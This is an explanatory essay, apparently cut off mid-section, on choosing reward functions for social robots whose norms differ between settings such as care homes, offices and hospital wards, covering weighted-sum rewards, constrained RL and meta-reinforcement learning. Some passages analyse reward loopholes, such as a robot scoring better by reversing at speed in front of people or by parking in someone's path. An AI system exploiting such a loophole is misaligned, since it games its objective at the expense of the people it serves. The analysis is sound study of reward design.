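# Choosing reward functions for robots that must follow different social norms in different settings, and meta-reinforcement learning as a way to adapt them

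## Robots, reward functions and norms that change with the setting

A social robot is one that shares a space with people and has to behave in ways they will accept. Some hold conversations or give lessons. Others only carry meals, laundry or medicine between rooms, but they still have to get past people in corridors. One way to produce acceptable behaviour is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and gradually comes to favour those that score well. The score represents everything the robot's makers want from it, including good manners.

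*Variational Meta Reinforcement Learning for Social Robotics* (Ballou, Alameda-Pineda and Reinke, 2022) uses the example of a delivery robot that works in both a care home for the elderly and an office to explain why a single behaviour is not enough. In the care home, the robot should keep its distance, because residents may feel unsafe when a machine comes close. Office workers probably mind less, and the robot arrives sooner if it passes nearer to them. A robot with the behaviour that suits the care home would make slow, unnecessary detours in the office, while one with the behaviour that suits the office would frighten residents. A distance halfway between the two would still slow the robot a little too much in the office and bring it a little too close to people in the care home.

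Engineers could write separate rules for each place by hand, for example as a finite state machine (a list of modes with conditions for switching between them). Ballou and colleagues think this is often not feasible because places full of people are so complicated. With RL, engineers instead have to write the right score, and training produces the behaviour.

### How a reward function produces behaviour

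RL divides time into steps. At each step the robot is in a *state*, which in practice means the readings from its cameras, microphones and other sensors. It takes an *action*, which is a command to its motors. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, since people move unpredictably. The robot also receives a number, the *reward*, computed by the *reward function*. A *transition* records the state, action, reward and next state for one step. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

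Training does not aim at the largest reward on the next step. It aims at the largest *return*, the total reward from now on, with later rewards counted for less. Ballou and colleagues write the expected return from time step $t$ as

$$G_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, R(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k}, s_{t+k+1})\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward function, $s$ and $a$ are states and actions, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward that comes 20 steps later counts for about 36% of the same reward now. With a lower $\gamma$, the robot gives later rewards even less weight.

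A made-up example shows how much a robot's behavior can depend on one number. Our delivery robot earns 10 points on arrival. The short route takes 20 steps and passes close to somebody on steps 10, 11 and 12. A detour takes 30 steps and goes near nobody. The designer sets a small penalty for each step close to a person in the office and a large one in the care home. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95.

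| Penalty per close step | Return, short route | Return, detour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (office) | 3.41 | 2.26 |
| 2 (care home) | 0.18 | 2.26 |

The robot's best policy is to take the short route in the office and the detour in the care home, though the building, the person and the robot are the same in both rows. The best route changes from the short one to the detour at a penalty of about 0.84, so raising the penalty from 0.2 to 0.8 would not change the robot's route, but raising it further to 0.9 would. This makes it hard for a designer to predict the robot's behavior from the numbers alone.

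Real reward functions are usually weighted sums of several such components. According to *SoGuDiff* (2026), a paper on robot navigation, designers may set the weights by hand or infer them from human demonstrations. Either way, somebody has to know which behaviour is right for the setting, and among people that depends on social norms.

### What a social norm is

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction, in a given community, to perform or not to perform an action in a given setting. They add two conditions. Enough members of the community must demand of each other, to some degree, that they follow the instruction, and enough of them must actually follow it. In symbols, a norm is a tuple (an ordered list) of five things:

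$$N := \langle S, C, A, D_f, P \rangle$$

$S$ is the community, $C$ is the setting, which Malle and colleagues call the "context", and $A$ is the action. $D$ is the deontic operator, which makes the action something to do or avoid, and its subscript $f$ is the force of the demand. They put operator and force on one scale, from −1 for the strongest prohibition, through 0 for a permission, to +1 for the strongest prescription. $P$ is prevalence, the extent to which the community follows the norm.

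For the robot in the care home, $A$ might be "pass within a metre of a person", $S$ the residents, staff and visitors, and $C$ a corridor during the day. $D_f$ might be −0.7, and $P$ high. In the office, $D_f$ for the same action might be −0.2. Both figures are guesses, but people express such differences of degree in ordinary language. Malle and colleagues report that people agree fairly well on how to rank phrases like "frowned upon" and "forbidden" by strength.

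A norm differs from a preference in that people demand it of each other. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody demands that others do, so it is only a widespread preference. Queueing in a coffee shop is a norm because people both do it and expect it of each other. A robot that learns from rewards can easily miss this difference. If one resident likes the robot to come close and rewards it for doing so, nothing in the reward function shows that this was one person's taste rather than the custom of the house.

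Values are ideals, such as loyalty, that people can honour through many actions, while a norm specifies an action and the setting in which it applies. A care home may value its residents' dignity, but someone must specify which actions respect dignity, and in which settings, before a robot can be scored on it.

Malle and colleagues doubt that rewards can fully capture social norms. In the standard model of RL, the Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and an action is judged by the reward for the transition it causes. For a robot built on this model, they write, "the end entirely justifies the means". Whether the robot tells someone news politely or bluntly, the person ends up informed, so both would earn the same reward. One could reply that politeness leaves the listener happier, but then the robot needs a model of how listeners feel, which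 is a demanding requirement for a delivery robot.

The formula above is less restrictive than this argument suggests, because $R$ takes the action as an input as well as the states, so a designer can penalise bluntness directly. Their objection about units is harder to answer. Designers can measure the time or energy a robot saves in fixed units, but they can only assign a value to politeness, and that value may shift as the community changes or new situations arise. Malle and colleagues would treat efficiency as one more norm, a mild prescription with a force of perhaps 0.3, to be weighed against the others. They would also penalise the robot for violations but never reward it for compliance, because it obeys countless prohibitions at any moment, and a reward for each would add up without limit. In 2020 this was still a sketch that they had not fully tested.

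Other researchers object to fixing any norms in advance. *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites the view of Brinck and colleagues that norms emerge from behaviour rather than the reverse, and describes a move towards robots that respond on the spot to people's faces, gaze and posture. This seems right as a warning against treating any list of norms as final. But a robot that adjusts on the spot still needs a standard for telling better reactions from worse ones, and that standard may differ between a ward and an office.

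### How far norms depend on the setting

A designer could write norms down once if most of them held everywhere. To test whether they do, Malle and colleagues showed 80 people recruited online pictures of scenes such as a library, a beach and a restaurant. Each participant saw four of eight scenes, one at a time, and had up to 60 seconds to type either what one is supposed to do there or what one is not allowed to do there. Two assistants then grouped answers with the same meaning, and the researchers kept the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each scene, for a total of 80 of each kind.

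What people should do differs almost entirely between a library and a beach, but a fair part of what they should not do is the same. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in the top ten of only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. A typical prohibition also appeared in about one of the seven other scenes.

The figures probably overstate how local norms are, because participants had a minute to type whatever came to mind, and a norm can apply in a place without anyone thinking of it. In a second study, Malle and colleagues gave 100 people lists of norms, half from the scene in the picture and half borrowed from other scenes. Participants accepted more than 90% of the scene's own prescriptions. They also accepted about half of the borrowed ones, which would be unlikely if seven in eight prescriptions applied in only one place. The gap between a scene's own norms and borrowed ones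 was much smaller for prohibitions, though still statistically significant. Participants also recognised a scene's own prescriptions faster than borrowed ones, but showed no such difference for prohibitions.

So the contrast between prescriptions and prohibitions held up under both methods, and it matters for robots. The rule in the example of the care home and the office, not to crowd people, is a prohibition, the kind of norm that tends to hold across more settings. It presumably applies in both places, but with different force. The two studies measured only whether people named or accepted a norm, not how strongly they would insist on it. They therefore provide little evidence about the variation that most concerns Ballou and colleagues, where the same rule weighs more in one building than in the next. Their questions were also about people in human roles, such as a waitress in a restaurant,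 and a community might not demand the same of a robot.

*Walking with Robots* (2026), a study of people and robots in transit spaces, concludes from earlier experiments that no single distance is right everywhere, because how close people want an approaching robot to come can vary with the situation, their culture and their personality. Designers also can't look up the right distance in a set of formal rules. *ACME* (2026), a dataset of how people and robots move around each other in several cultures, points out that self-driving cars have lane markings, traffic lights and right-of-way laws, while a robot among pedestrians has to follow guidelines that are informal and often implicit.

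Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that norms can arise at the level of a country, a community or even a single family. In *LUDIUS*, their simulated test of household robots, they devote 100 of the 750 scored episodes to a family's celebration of Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and give the robot the household's rules explicitly. The robots run on vision-language models, which take in images and text. Across the benchmark, these models tended to do worse when they had to carry out a request within safety constraints and household rules, so knowing a household's rules is evidently not enough to act well in it.

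### One robot, two kinds of ward

The scenes pictured in Malle's studies differ as much as a beach and a restaurant, but a robot designer is more likely to face differences between two floors of one building. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, spent time in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot and compared its medical units with its post-partum units, which care for mothers and babies after birth. Staff in the post-partum units fitted the robot into their work and social life. In the medical units, the robot disrupted work and staff resisted it.

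Mutlu and Forlizzi trace the difference to the patients, who gave the two kinds of unit different workflows, goals and social relations, and even different ways of using the corridor. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions and felt the robot created more work than it saved. Traffic and clutter in its path made it break down. In *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review of 47 publications, Ohneberg, Stöbich and colleagues (2023) add that the medical ward was noisy and stressful, with emergencies and patients to move, and that the robot ran into objects and people there. Some staff abused it physically and verbally, while nurses in obstetrics called their relationship with it friendly.

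Much of the trouble came from the robot's manners. The robot, a box-shaped machine called TUG, announced its arrival aloud but could not tell whether anyone was free to listen. In *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post on the study, a nurse recalls swearing at it for doing this during a phone call, and another worker complains that it "doesn't have the manners we teach our children". In the same post, Mutlu explains that the robot had one set of social behaviours, which suited a relaxed post-natal ward but seemed demanding on a busy oncology ward. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist* (2010), the manufacturer, Aethon, was using the findings to improve the robot's design.

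A new reward function might teach a robot to wait before it speaks or to give way to a nurse pushing a bed, but it would not clear the corridor. *A robot as a co-worker?* (Boinot, 2010), a short summary of the study, describes another problem. The robot kept fixed hours and needed someone to load it, but in oncology that person was often away with a patient. Ohneberg and colleagues report that nurses on both kinds of ward disliked it when the robot stopped in a corridor for several minutes, because it might be in the way in an emergency. That fits Malle's data, in which prohibitions carry over between settings more often than other norms do.

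This was fieldwork at a single hospital, not an experiment, so we can't tell from it how much each cause contributed. But the robot behaved the same way on every ward, so the robot alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A single reward function tuned for the whole hospital would have been wrong for some of its floors.

More recent observations also support this, though less directly. In *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026) observed nursing staff for 53 hours at a large medical centre in New England, in an emergency department, intensive care, pre- and post-surgical areas, and a general ward. They listed 78 barriers to robots and similar technology. One unit was a long narrow hallway, another was U-shaped, a third was a set of pods, and a fourth was spread over two floors. Policies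 and unit cultures also varied, and the researchers warn that staff in one unit may reject a technology that another unit in the same organisation likes. They saw few robots in use, so the study is evidence of how much the settings differ, not of how staff treat a robot.

Norms can differ even within a single corridor. *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals* (Tornbjerg and Kanstrup, 2021) examines the basement of a Danish hospital where mobile robots hauled heavy carts for the kitchen staff. The hospital had divided the hallways into a lane for pedestrians and cyclists and a lane for trucks, but had not formally assigned the robots to either. It then painted lanes for the robots at the junctions, but the robots failed to keep to them because they had to steer around people and objects on the floor.

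The kitchen staff had been promised some relief from heavy work, but the robots only delayed the porters, who drove the trucks. Some frustrated workers switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them. In Malle's tuple, the two groups had the same setting and action but differed in the community $S$. Choosing a reward function that determines how long a robot may block the hallway therefore also means choosing whose demands count.

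A setting therefore has to mean more than a place, but robotics has no agreed term for what else it includes. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) found 58 papers that made substantial use of the term "social context", only four of which defined it. One defined it as the positions and speeds of the other people and robots nearby. Another included the physical surroundings, how the interaction is organised, who ranks above whom, and each person's role, which is much closer to what separated the oncology ward from the post-natal one.

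Norms can change even within a single hospital ward. Malle and colleagues give the example of a nursing robot with the norm "be quiet in a patient's room". The robot soon also needs norms for answering when the patient asks a question and announcing itself when it brings medicine. These norms are compatible, despite seeming to clash, because the second and third apply in narrower settings within the first. The presence of a doctor or a visitor would divide the setting further.

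### The designer's problem

With ordinary RL, a designer writes a reward function for each new setting and trains a policy on it. Training is slow, and Ballou and colleagues call the need for large amounts of data the most prominent problem of RL in social robotics. In each new environment, the robot has to collect hours of observations while it is still learning how to behave. This might be tolerable for two settings, such as a care home and an office, but it is much worse if every ward, and perhaps every shift, may need its own policy.

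The designer also does not know beforehand which reward function is right. The norms are mostly unwritten, and the people who hold them may not be able to state them when asked, let alone say how large the penalty should be for passing close to someone. Malle and colleagues think specifying the norms in full would probably be too cumbersome and learning from observation alone would be misleading, partly because people who obey a prohibition give the robot no violations to learn from. For a nursing robot, they would start with surveys, training materials, hospital manuals and interviews, then use feedback from the community to correct the result.

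A designer who doesn't know the right reward function has to try several and watch what the robot does under each. With ordinary RL, each try requires a full round of training, so testing ten candidates for one ward takes ten rounds, and the next ward requires starting over. Ballou and colleagues try to reduce the training needed for each attempt by using meta-reinforcement learning, which trains a robot on many reward functions so that it can learn a new one from little data. People in a new setting can then try several candidates and keep the one that suits them.

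## Writing social norms as a reward function

People who want to compare several reward functions in a ward or an office need a way of writing them that makes it easy to turn one into another. The usual weighted sum does this. The designer writes a few reward components, each of which scores one thing, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

$$R(s) = \sum_i w_i \, r_i(s)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from component $i$ in state $s$, and $w_i$ is its weight. In the navigation experiments of Ballou and colleagues, every task uses the same components, and only the weights change. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Fixing the sum does not limit the designer, because multiplying a reward function by a positive number does not change the best policy. Only the ratios between the weights matter, so a designer with five components has four numbers to choose.

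In terms of Malle's definition of a norm, a component describes the action, and its weight represents how strongly people demand or forbid it. The setting determines which weights apply. The formula does not represent the community or how widely its members follow the norm.

### Five components for crossing a room

Ballou and colleagues simulate an empty room of 15 by 10 metres, in which five people walk about and a robot has to reach a target without disturbing them. The goal component stands for the errand itself:

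$$R_g = 1 - \frac{d(r,g)}{D}$$

The distance from the robot to its goal is $d(r,g)$, and $D$ is a constant that keeps the score between −1 and 1. A robot at its goal scores 1.

The collision component is the plainest of prohibitions, not to bump into anyone:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the robot is closer than } d_c \text{ to a person} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_c$ is the distance that counts as a collision. The social component covers the milder rule against crowding people:

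$$R_s = \min_i \left[\frac{d(r,h_i)}{d_s} - 1\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is person $i$, and the constant $d_s$ is the radius of a person's comfort zone. A robot at half that distance scores −0.5. Because the formula takes a minimum, only the nearest person counts, so squeezing between two people is penalised no more than passing one of them at the same distance. Ballou and colleagues describe a penalty for entering the comfort zone, but the printed formula has no upper limit, so outside the zone the component becomes a reward that grows with distance. Malle and colleagues warned against rewarding compliance in this way.

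The approach component should keep the robot from drawing attention to itself. It builds on a measure by Satake and colleagues of how aware people are of an approaching robot, and multiplies a visibility score by a direction score:

$$R_a = \min_i \; R_{\text{visible},i} \cdot R_{\text{direction},i}$$

$$R_{\text{visible},i} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\theta_i}{\theta_{th}} & \theta_i < \theta_{th} \\[2ex] -\dfrac{\theta_i - \theta_{th}}{\pi - \theta_{th}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{direction},i} = \begin{cases} 1 - \dfrac{\theta_i}{\pi/2} & \theta_i < \theta_{th} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

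The angle $\theta_i$ is 0 when the robot is straight ahead of person $i$ and $\pi$ when it is directly behind. The person can see the robot when $\theta_i$ is within the threshold $\theta_{th}$.

These formulas do not match their stated purpose. Ballou and colleagues want to reward low awareness, but a robot straight ahead of someone scores 1 and a robot directly behind scores −1, so a positive weight would reward the robot for being in people's view. The direction score should measure whether the robot is coming closer, but it depends only on the robot's position, not its motion. The code may well differ from the paper. The sign error might come from Satake's work, where the robot approaches pedestrians and presumably benefits from being noticed.

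Last comes the velocity component, a rule against rushing at people from the front:

$$R_v = \min_i \begin{cases} -e^{v}\left(1 - \dfrac{\theta_i}{\theta_{th}}\right) & \theta_i < \theta_{th} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot directly in front of a person scores −1 when standing still, −2.7 at 1 metre per second and −7.4 at its top speed of 2 metres per second. The goal and collision components never go below −1, so the same weight can have several times as much effect on this component. The score does not depend on distance, so a person facing the robot from across the room affects it as much as one at arm's length. There may also be a loophole, because the robot's velocity commands run from −2 to 2 metres per second. If $v$ keeps its sign, reversing at full speed in front of someone scores −0.14, which is better than the score for standing still. DeepMind (2020) calls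 exploiting such loopholes specification gaming, and attributes it to the misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm.

The whole reward function is then

$$R = w_g R_g + w_c R_c + w_s R_s + w_a R_a + w_v R_v$$

The first term of the published formula has the approach component in place of the goal component. This is clearly a misprint, since the list of weights beside the formula includes $w_g$.

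### How the weights decide a route

Suppose that $D$ is 15 metres and $d_s$ is 2 metres, both illustrative values, and that only the goal and social components have any weight. A direct route puts the robot 3 metres from its goal and 1 metre from a person, for a goal score of 0.8 and a social score of −0.5. A detour puts it 6 metres from the goal and 2 metres from the person, for a goal score of 0.6 and a social score of 0.

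| Goal weight | Social weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The upper row might suit an office and the lower one a care home. The two routes tie when $0.8w_g - 0.5(1 - w_g) = 0.6w_g$, which gives a goal weight of 5/7, or about 0.71.

The weights may be easier to understand as a trade-off in metres. A metre of progress adds $w_g/15$ to the reward, and a metre of intrusion into somebody's comfort zone subtracts $w_s/2$. With the office weights, the robot should come a metre closer to a person whenever this gains it more than 1.9 metres of progress. With the care-home weights, it has to gain more than 11 metres. The direct route gains 3 metres, which is enough in the office but not in the care home. Care-home staff could probably judge a trade-off in metres, but few of them could say whether a social weight should be 0.5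 or 0.6.

The trade-off depends on the constants as well as the weights. If the designer sets $D$ to 18 metres, roughly the diagonal of the room, the routes tie at a goal weight of 0.75 instead. The social component also has no upper limit. If the detour passed 4 metres from the person, the printed formula would give a social reward of 1, and the detour would win by 0.68 to 0.54 even with the office weights. The robot would then take a longer route to give people more space than they need. Capping the component at 0 brings the detour's score back to 0.48.

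### What designers put into their rewards now

Kabir and Mysorewala (2025), in *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots*, survey more than 100 studies that train robots with deep RL, in which neural networks represent the policy. They report that every study rewards arrival and penalises collisions and uncomfortable closeness. Some designers also penalise lateness, moving against the flow of pedestrians, or cutting through a group. Others reward smooth turns or mark out zones around people, with shapes that may depend on what each person is doing.

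Kabir and Mysorewala warn that each addition can cause problems: time penalties may not help in dense crowds, where safety and norms come first; strict zones can make the robot inefficient; and rewards for particular angles may tie it to one style of movement.

The reward function in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (Vaglio, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of current practice. The robot senses its surroundings with a laser scanner at ankle height and is meant to stop when someone crosses its path. The comfort penalty avoids several of the problems above because it starts only within half a metre of a person, adds up over everyone nearby, and grows with the robot's speed.

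They also penalise collisions according to blame. If the robot is moving and hits a person who was within 1.5 metres and inside a 90-degree cone in front of it, the penalty is 50. The penalty is 30 for hitting a wall or another obstacle and 9 for running out of time. Any other contact with a person has a penalty of only 3.5, on the grounds that the robot was nearly stationary or could not reasonably have seen the person coming. This seems closer to how people judge collisions than a flat penalty for contact. But the rule for assigning blame is crude, since a robot that swings its side into someone standing just outside the cone receives the lower penalty.

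To teach the robot to yield, Vaglio and colleagues reward it for stopping while somebody is in the cone and penalise it for moving. They switch off a separate reward for speed at those moments so that it can't outweigh the reward for stopping, but they leave on the rewards for progress and for heading towards the goal. The best policy reached its goal in 95.1% of simulated runs but stopped in only 32.4% of the time steps in which someone was in the cone. The remaining rewards may partly explain the low stopping rate, though the experiment did not isolate their effect. A higher stopping rate is not always better. A conventional planner stopped in 64.5% of such steps but ran out of time in a fifth of its runs, probably because it often froze near people.

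Rewarding the robot for stopping could teach it to block people's way. With the published numbers, a robot that parks 75 centimetres in front of someone who is standing still receives 0.05 per step for yielding and loses 0.02 per step as a time penalty, so it gains 0.03 for each step it stays there. The trained policy ran out of time in only 0.7% of runs, so it evidently did not learn to do this, but another policy might.

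Designers choose most of these numbers by judgement. In *RLSLM*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead take theirs from behavioural experiments in which psychologists measured how uncomfortable people feel when someone is at various positions around them. Discomfort falls with the square of the distance and is greater in front of a person than behind. A single weight balances discomfort against progress and energy. The printed reward function adds discomfort where it should subtract it, but the code presumably has the right sign, since the simulated robot made wider detours as the weight rose.

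### When progress pays for a violation

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on other terms can outweigh the penalty for breaking any rule. Most people mean something stricter by a prohibition. A nurse who says that the robot must not bump into patients means that it must not do so even to deliver medicine much earlier.

A surprisingly small gain in progress can outweigh the penalty for a collision because rewards add up over time. With Ballou's goal and collision components weighted equally and a discount factor of 0.95, the robot loses 1 for one step of contact. If pushing past a person leaves it 3 metres nearer to its goal than it would have been, it gains 0.2 on every later step, which makes up for the penalty after six steps.

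A designer can increase the penalty for entering the comfort zone, but only by giving the other components less relative weight. In the example of the two routes, going from 15 metres away to the goal raises the goal component by 1. To ensure that the robot never comes even 10 centimetres inside the comfort zone for that reward, the designer would have to cut the goal weight to below 0.05, which would leave the robot little incentive to set off at all. In Ballou's simulation, too, a robot with heavy weights on the social components could fail to reach its target.

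Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, found the same kind of trade-off in a simulated delivery task on a grid, where some squares held vases that broke if the agent stepped on them. The more weight the delivery reward had, the more vases the agent broke. With suitable weights, it avoided the vases and still made a fair number of deliveries. A weighted sum can therefore produce behaviour that respects a prohibition, but it doesn't guarantee it, and a small change in the weights or the surroundings may make the violation worthwhile again.

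Weighted sums also exclude some compromises. Suppose the example had a third route, 4.8 metres from the goal and 1.4 metres from the person, with scores of 0.68 and −0.3. It would be better for the person than the direct route and faster than the detour, and some staff might well prefer it. But no choice of weights makes it the best of the three. At a goal weight of 5/7, it scores 0.40 and the other two tie at 0.43. At any other weight, one of them is further ahead. The third route lies outside what Peschl and colleagues call the convex coverage set, which contains the trade-offs that some choice of weights can reach.

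Here the designer has to change a component rather than a weight. If the social penalty grows with the square of the intrusion, the middle route scores highest at goal weights between about 0.53 and 0.57. That range is still narrow to find by trial and error.

### Behaviour that no reward function can single out

A *Markov* reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Some rules can't be expressed by any function of this form, however the designer combines the components.

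A robot in a corridor may pass everyone on the left or everyone on the right, but it should not switch between the two, because people need to be able to predict what it will do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that a Markov reward cannot express a similar task, "always go in the same direction". A Markov reward can make a given set of policies exactly the optimal ones only if that set can be described by listing the acceptable actions in each state. In the corridor, the list must include both left and right, so a robot that weaves from side to side always takes an acceptable action and must score as well as one that keeps to a single side.

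In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable behaviours, a partial ranking of behaviours, and a partial ranking of trajectories (the sequences of states and actions that a robot goes through). They proved that Markov rewards can express many, but not all, tasks of each kind. They also gave efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward function or report that none exists. These algorithms would be hard to use in a busy ward, where nobody can list the acceptable behaviours in advance.

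A standard solution is to add memory to the state. If the state records which side the robot chose first, a reward function can penalise switching. The designer then has to foresee what the robot needs to remember, and training has to cover a larger range of states. Memory matters for rules about order and consistency, such as knocking before entering a room or serving whoever has waited longest, but it hardly matters for rules such as keeping a distance or slowing down.

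### Mistakes in hand-written rewards

Even where a suitable reward function exists, designers often fail to write it. A reward that matches the true aim is often sparse, for example 1 on success and 0 otherwise. RL algorithms learn poorly from such rare signals, so designers usually substitute a reward that gives more frequent feedback and adjust it until the robot behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) examine the problems with this approach.

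Booth and colleagues confirmed in computational experiments that a reward function can overfit to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. They found further evidence in a controlled study that imitated how experts usually design rewards. If a designer tunes the reward values until the robot behaves well, those values may compensate for the quirks of one algorithm, and another algorithm may do worse with them.

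The results of Vaglio and colleagues fit this warning. They chose their reward weights through preliminary training runs, then trained their network with three algorithms. The resulting policies behaved quite differently, even though the reward function was the same. The policy from the first algorithm stopped for people in 32.4% of the relevant time steps, compared with 14.8% and 5.2% for the other two. Blameworthy collisions with people and collisions with obstacles together ended 3.3%, 10.1% and 14.6% of runs, respectively. The experiment can't show whether the reward suited the first algorithm or the first algorithm was better overall.

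Booth and colleagues also found that experts typically judge how good each action is in each state, one pair at a time, whereas RL maximises the total reward. Ballou's goal component shows how this can mislead. Scoring a robot higher when it is nearer its goal seems right, but taken literally, the formula rewards waiting just short of the goal, because a robot that arrives in the simulation receives a new one. A robot that waits 15 centimetres away scores 0.99 on every step, but if it reaches the goal and the next one is 5 metres away, its score drops to 0.67. Vaglio and colleagues and Kou and colleagues instead reward the reduction in distance since the previous step, so a robot that stands still earns nothing for progress.

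### Limits and explicit norms

If a prohibition is a limit, one option is to write it as one. In constrained RL, the designer keeps the forbidden thing out of the reward and counts it separately as a cost:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le b$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_C$ is its expected total cost, such as the number of steps in contact with people, and $b$ is the highest cost the designer will accept. A common way to solve this problem is the Lagrangian method, which maximises $J_R - \lambda (J_C - b)$. Training raises $\lambda$ while the policy's cost is above $b$ and lowers it when the cost is below $b$. $\lambda$ acts as a weight on the cost, but the designer sets only the acceptable amount of harm, and training finds the weight that achieves it. Kabir and Mysorewala mention one navigation study that uses this method to add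 safety constraints.

A limit suits many prohibitions better than a weighted sum, but it usually applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it with many harmless journeys and an occasional bad one. A limit of zero may also be unattainable, because people sometimes walk into robots. The designer then has to decide which contacts count, which again requires assigning blame. Ballou and colleagues accept that meta-RL cannot by itself guarantee safe behaviour, and leave adding safety constraints to future research.

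Another option is to write the norms out and have a program check whether the robot follows them. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019), in *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, express a norm as a statement about a role, an act and an object, such as "a buyer must pay with cash". The paper defines words like "must" and "before" precisely, in terms of what happens over time. Its simulated robot, Robby, has to fetch batteries from a shop. It must pick up the batteries, not other goods, and then pay at the till. A separate program keeps the history needed to check the norms, and marks each one as fulfilled, violated or neutral.

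The designer still has to turn these verdicts into rewards. Tomic and colleagues consider rewarding the robot only when it has fulfilled every norm, but such a reward is sparse. A fixed reward for each norm gives quicker feedback but has the same flaw as the weighted sum, since a robot can break one norm and still be rewarded for following the others. To prevent this, Tomic and colleagues stop all further reward after a violation. This seems reasonable in a simulation that soon restarts, but a robot on a ward has to carry on working. If it has already bumped into one patient, bumping into another would not reduce its reward.

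Explicit norms have an advantage when the setting changes, because a designer can specify what "buyer" and "goods" refer to in the new place without changing the norm. Tomic and colleagues trained a policy on such general categories in the shop and then applied it in a simulated factory. But their norms are either kept or broken, so they work well for "pay before you leave" and poorly for requiring a robot to keep its distance more strictly in a care home than in an office. A weighted sum can easily express that difference in degree.

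### The case for keeping the weights

Defenders of weighted sums can reply that the weights are easy to adjust and that people needn't choose them by hand. Some evidence supports both claims. As Kou and colleagues raised their social weight from 0 to 0.5, 1 and then 2, the simulated robot stopped taking the shortest path and made ever wider detours, until at 2 it was too cautious. A designer could find a reasonable value in a few tries. Peschl and colleagues let their agent learn the weights from comparisons between pairs of its own trajectories. In one of their tasks, 25 comparisons were enough to match the desired trade-off closely, although a program made the comparisons rather than a person.

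These replies are convincing for norms of degree, such as how much distance or delay is appropriate. They are less convincing for strict prohibitions, because learned weights can reach only the same trade-offs as hand-picked ones. Peschl's agent kept avoiding vases even when the comparisons favoured breaking them, but only because both learned reward components it combined already discouraged breakage.

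The safest arrangement is probably to use weights for matters of degree and to enforce the few strict limits separately, so that no choice of weights can override them. This matters especially for Ballou and colleagues, who draw the weights for their training tasks at random. If all combinations are equally likely, almost one task in five gives the collision component less than 5% of the total weight. In those tasks, the robot is penalized very little for bumping into people.

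## Inferring a reward function's representation from a few observations

When a designer changes a few reward weights and retrains a robot from scratch, the robot relearns much that hasn't changed, such as how its motors respond and how people walk. Meta-RL avoids this repetition by doing most of the training at an earlier stage.

### Training on a family of tasks

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe two nested loops. The inner loop adapts the policy to one task, using a small amount of experience from that task. The outer loop measures how well the adapted policies perform across many tasks, and changes the inner loop so that they perform better. In simplified form, the outer loop solves

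$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p(\tau)}\Big[\, J_\tau\big(f_\theta(\mathcal{D}_\tau)\big) \Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a task from the task family $p(\tau)$, and $\mathcal{D}_\tau$ is the experience the robot has collected in it. The inner loop $f_\theta$ turns this experience into a policy, $J_\tau$ is that policy's expected return on the task, and $\theta$ stands for everything the outer loop can change.

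Tasks in meta-RL may differ in their rewards, in how the world responds to actions, or in their starting states. In Ballou and colleagues' work, only the reward function differs. Their robots train on 100 randomly drawn reward functions and then adapt to 20 others from the same family.

Some versions of meta-RL count every reward from the robot's first step in a new task. Others leave an initial exploration period unscored. Ballou and colleagues, for example, allow 200 adaptation steps before they score the policy. A real robot could still bother people during those steps.

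Beck and colleagues point out two drawbacks. Meta-RL needs much more training data than ordinary RL, and the resulting robot may adapt badly to tasks unlike those it trained on. They give the example of a robot chef that trains in many kitchens so that it can quickly learn its way around a customer's. The extra training is worthwhile if the robot has to adapt often and mistakes in the new place are serious. A delivery robot that serves many wards seems to meet both conditions, provided that the training family includes the reward functions those wards will need.

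### Three designs

MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning) trains a good starting point for further training. On a new task, the robot collects some experience with its initial policy parameters $\phi_0$ and then takes one or more gradient steps, which are small changes in the direction that most improves the estimated return $\hat{J}_\tau$:

$$\phi_\tau = \phi_0 + \alpha \nabla \hat{J}_\tau(\phi_0)$$

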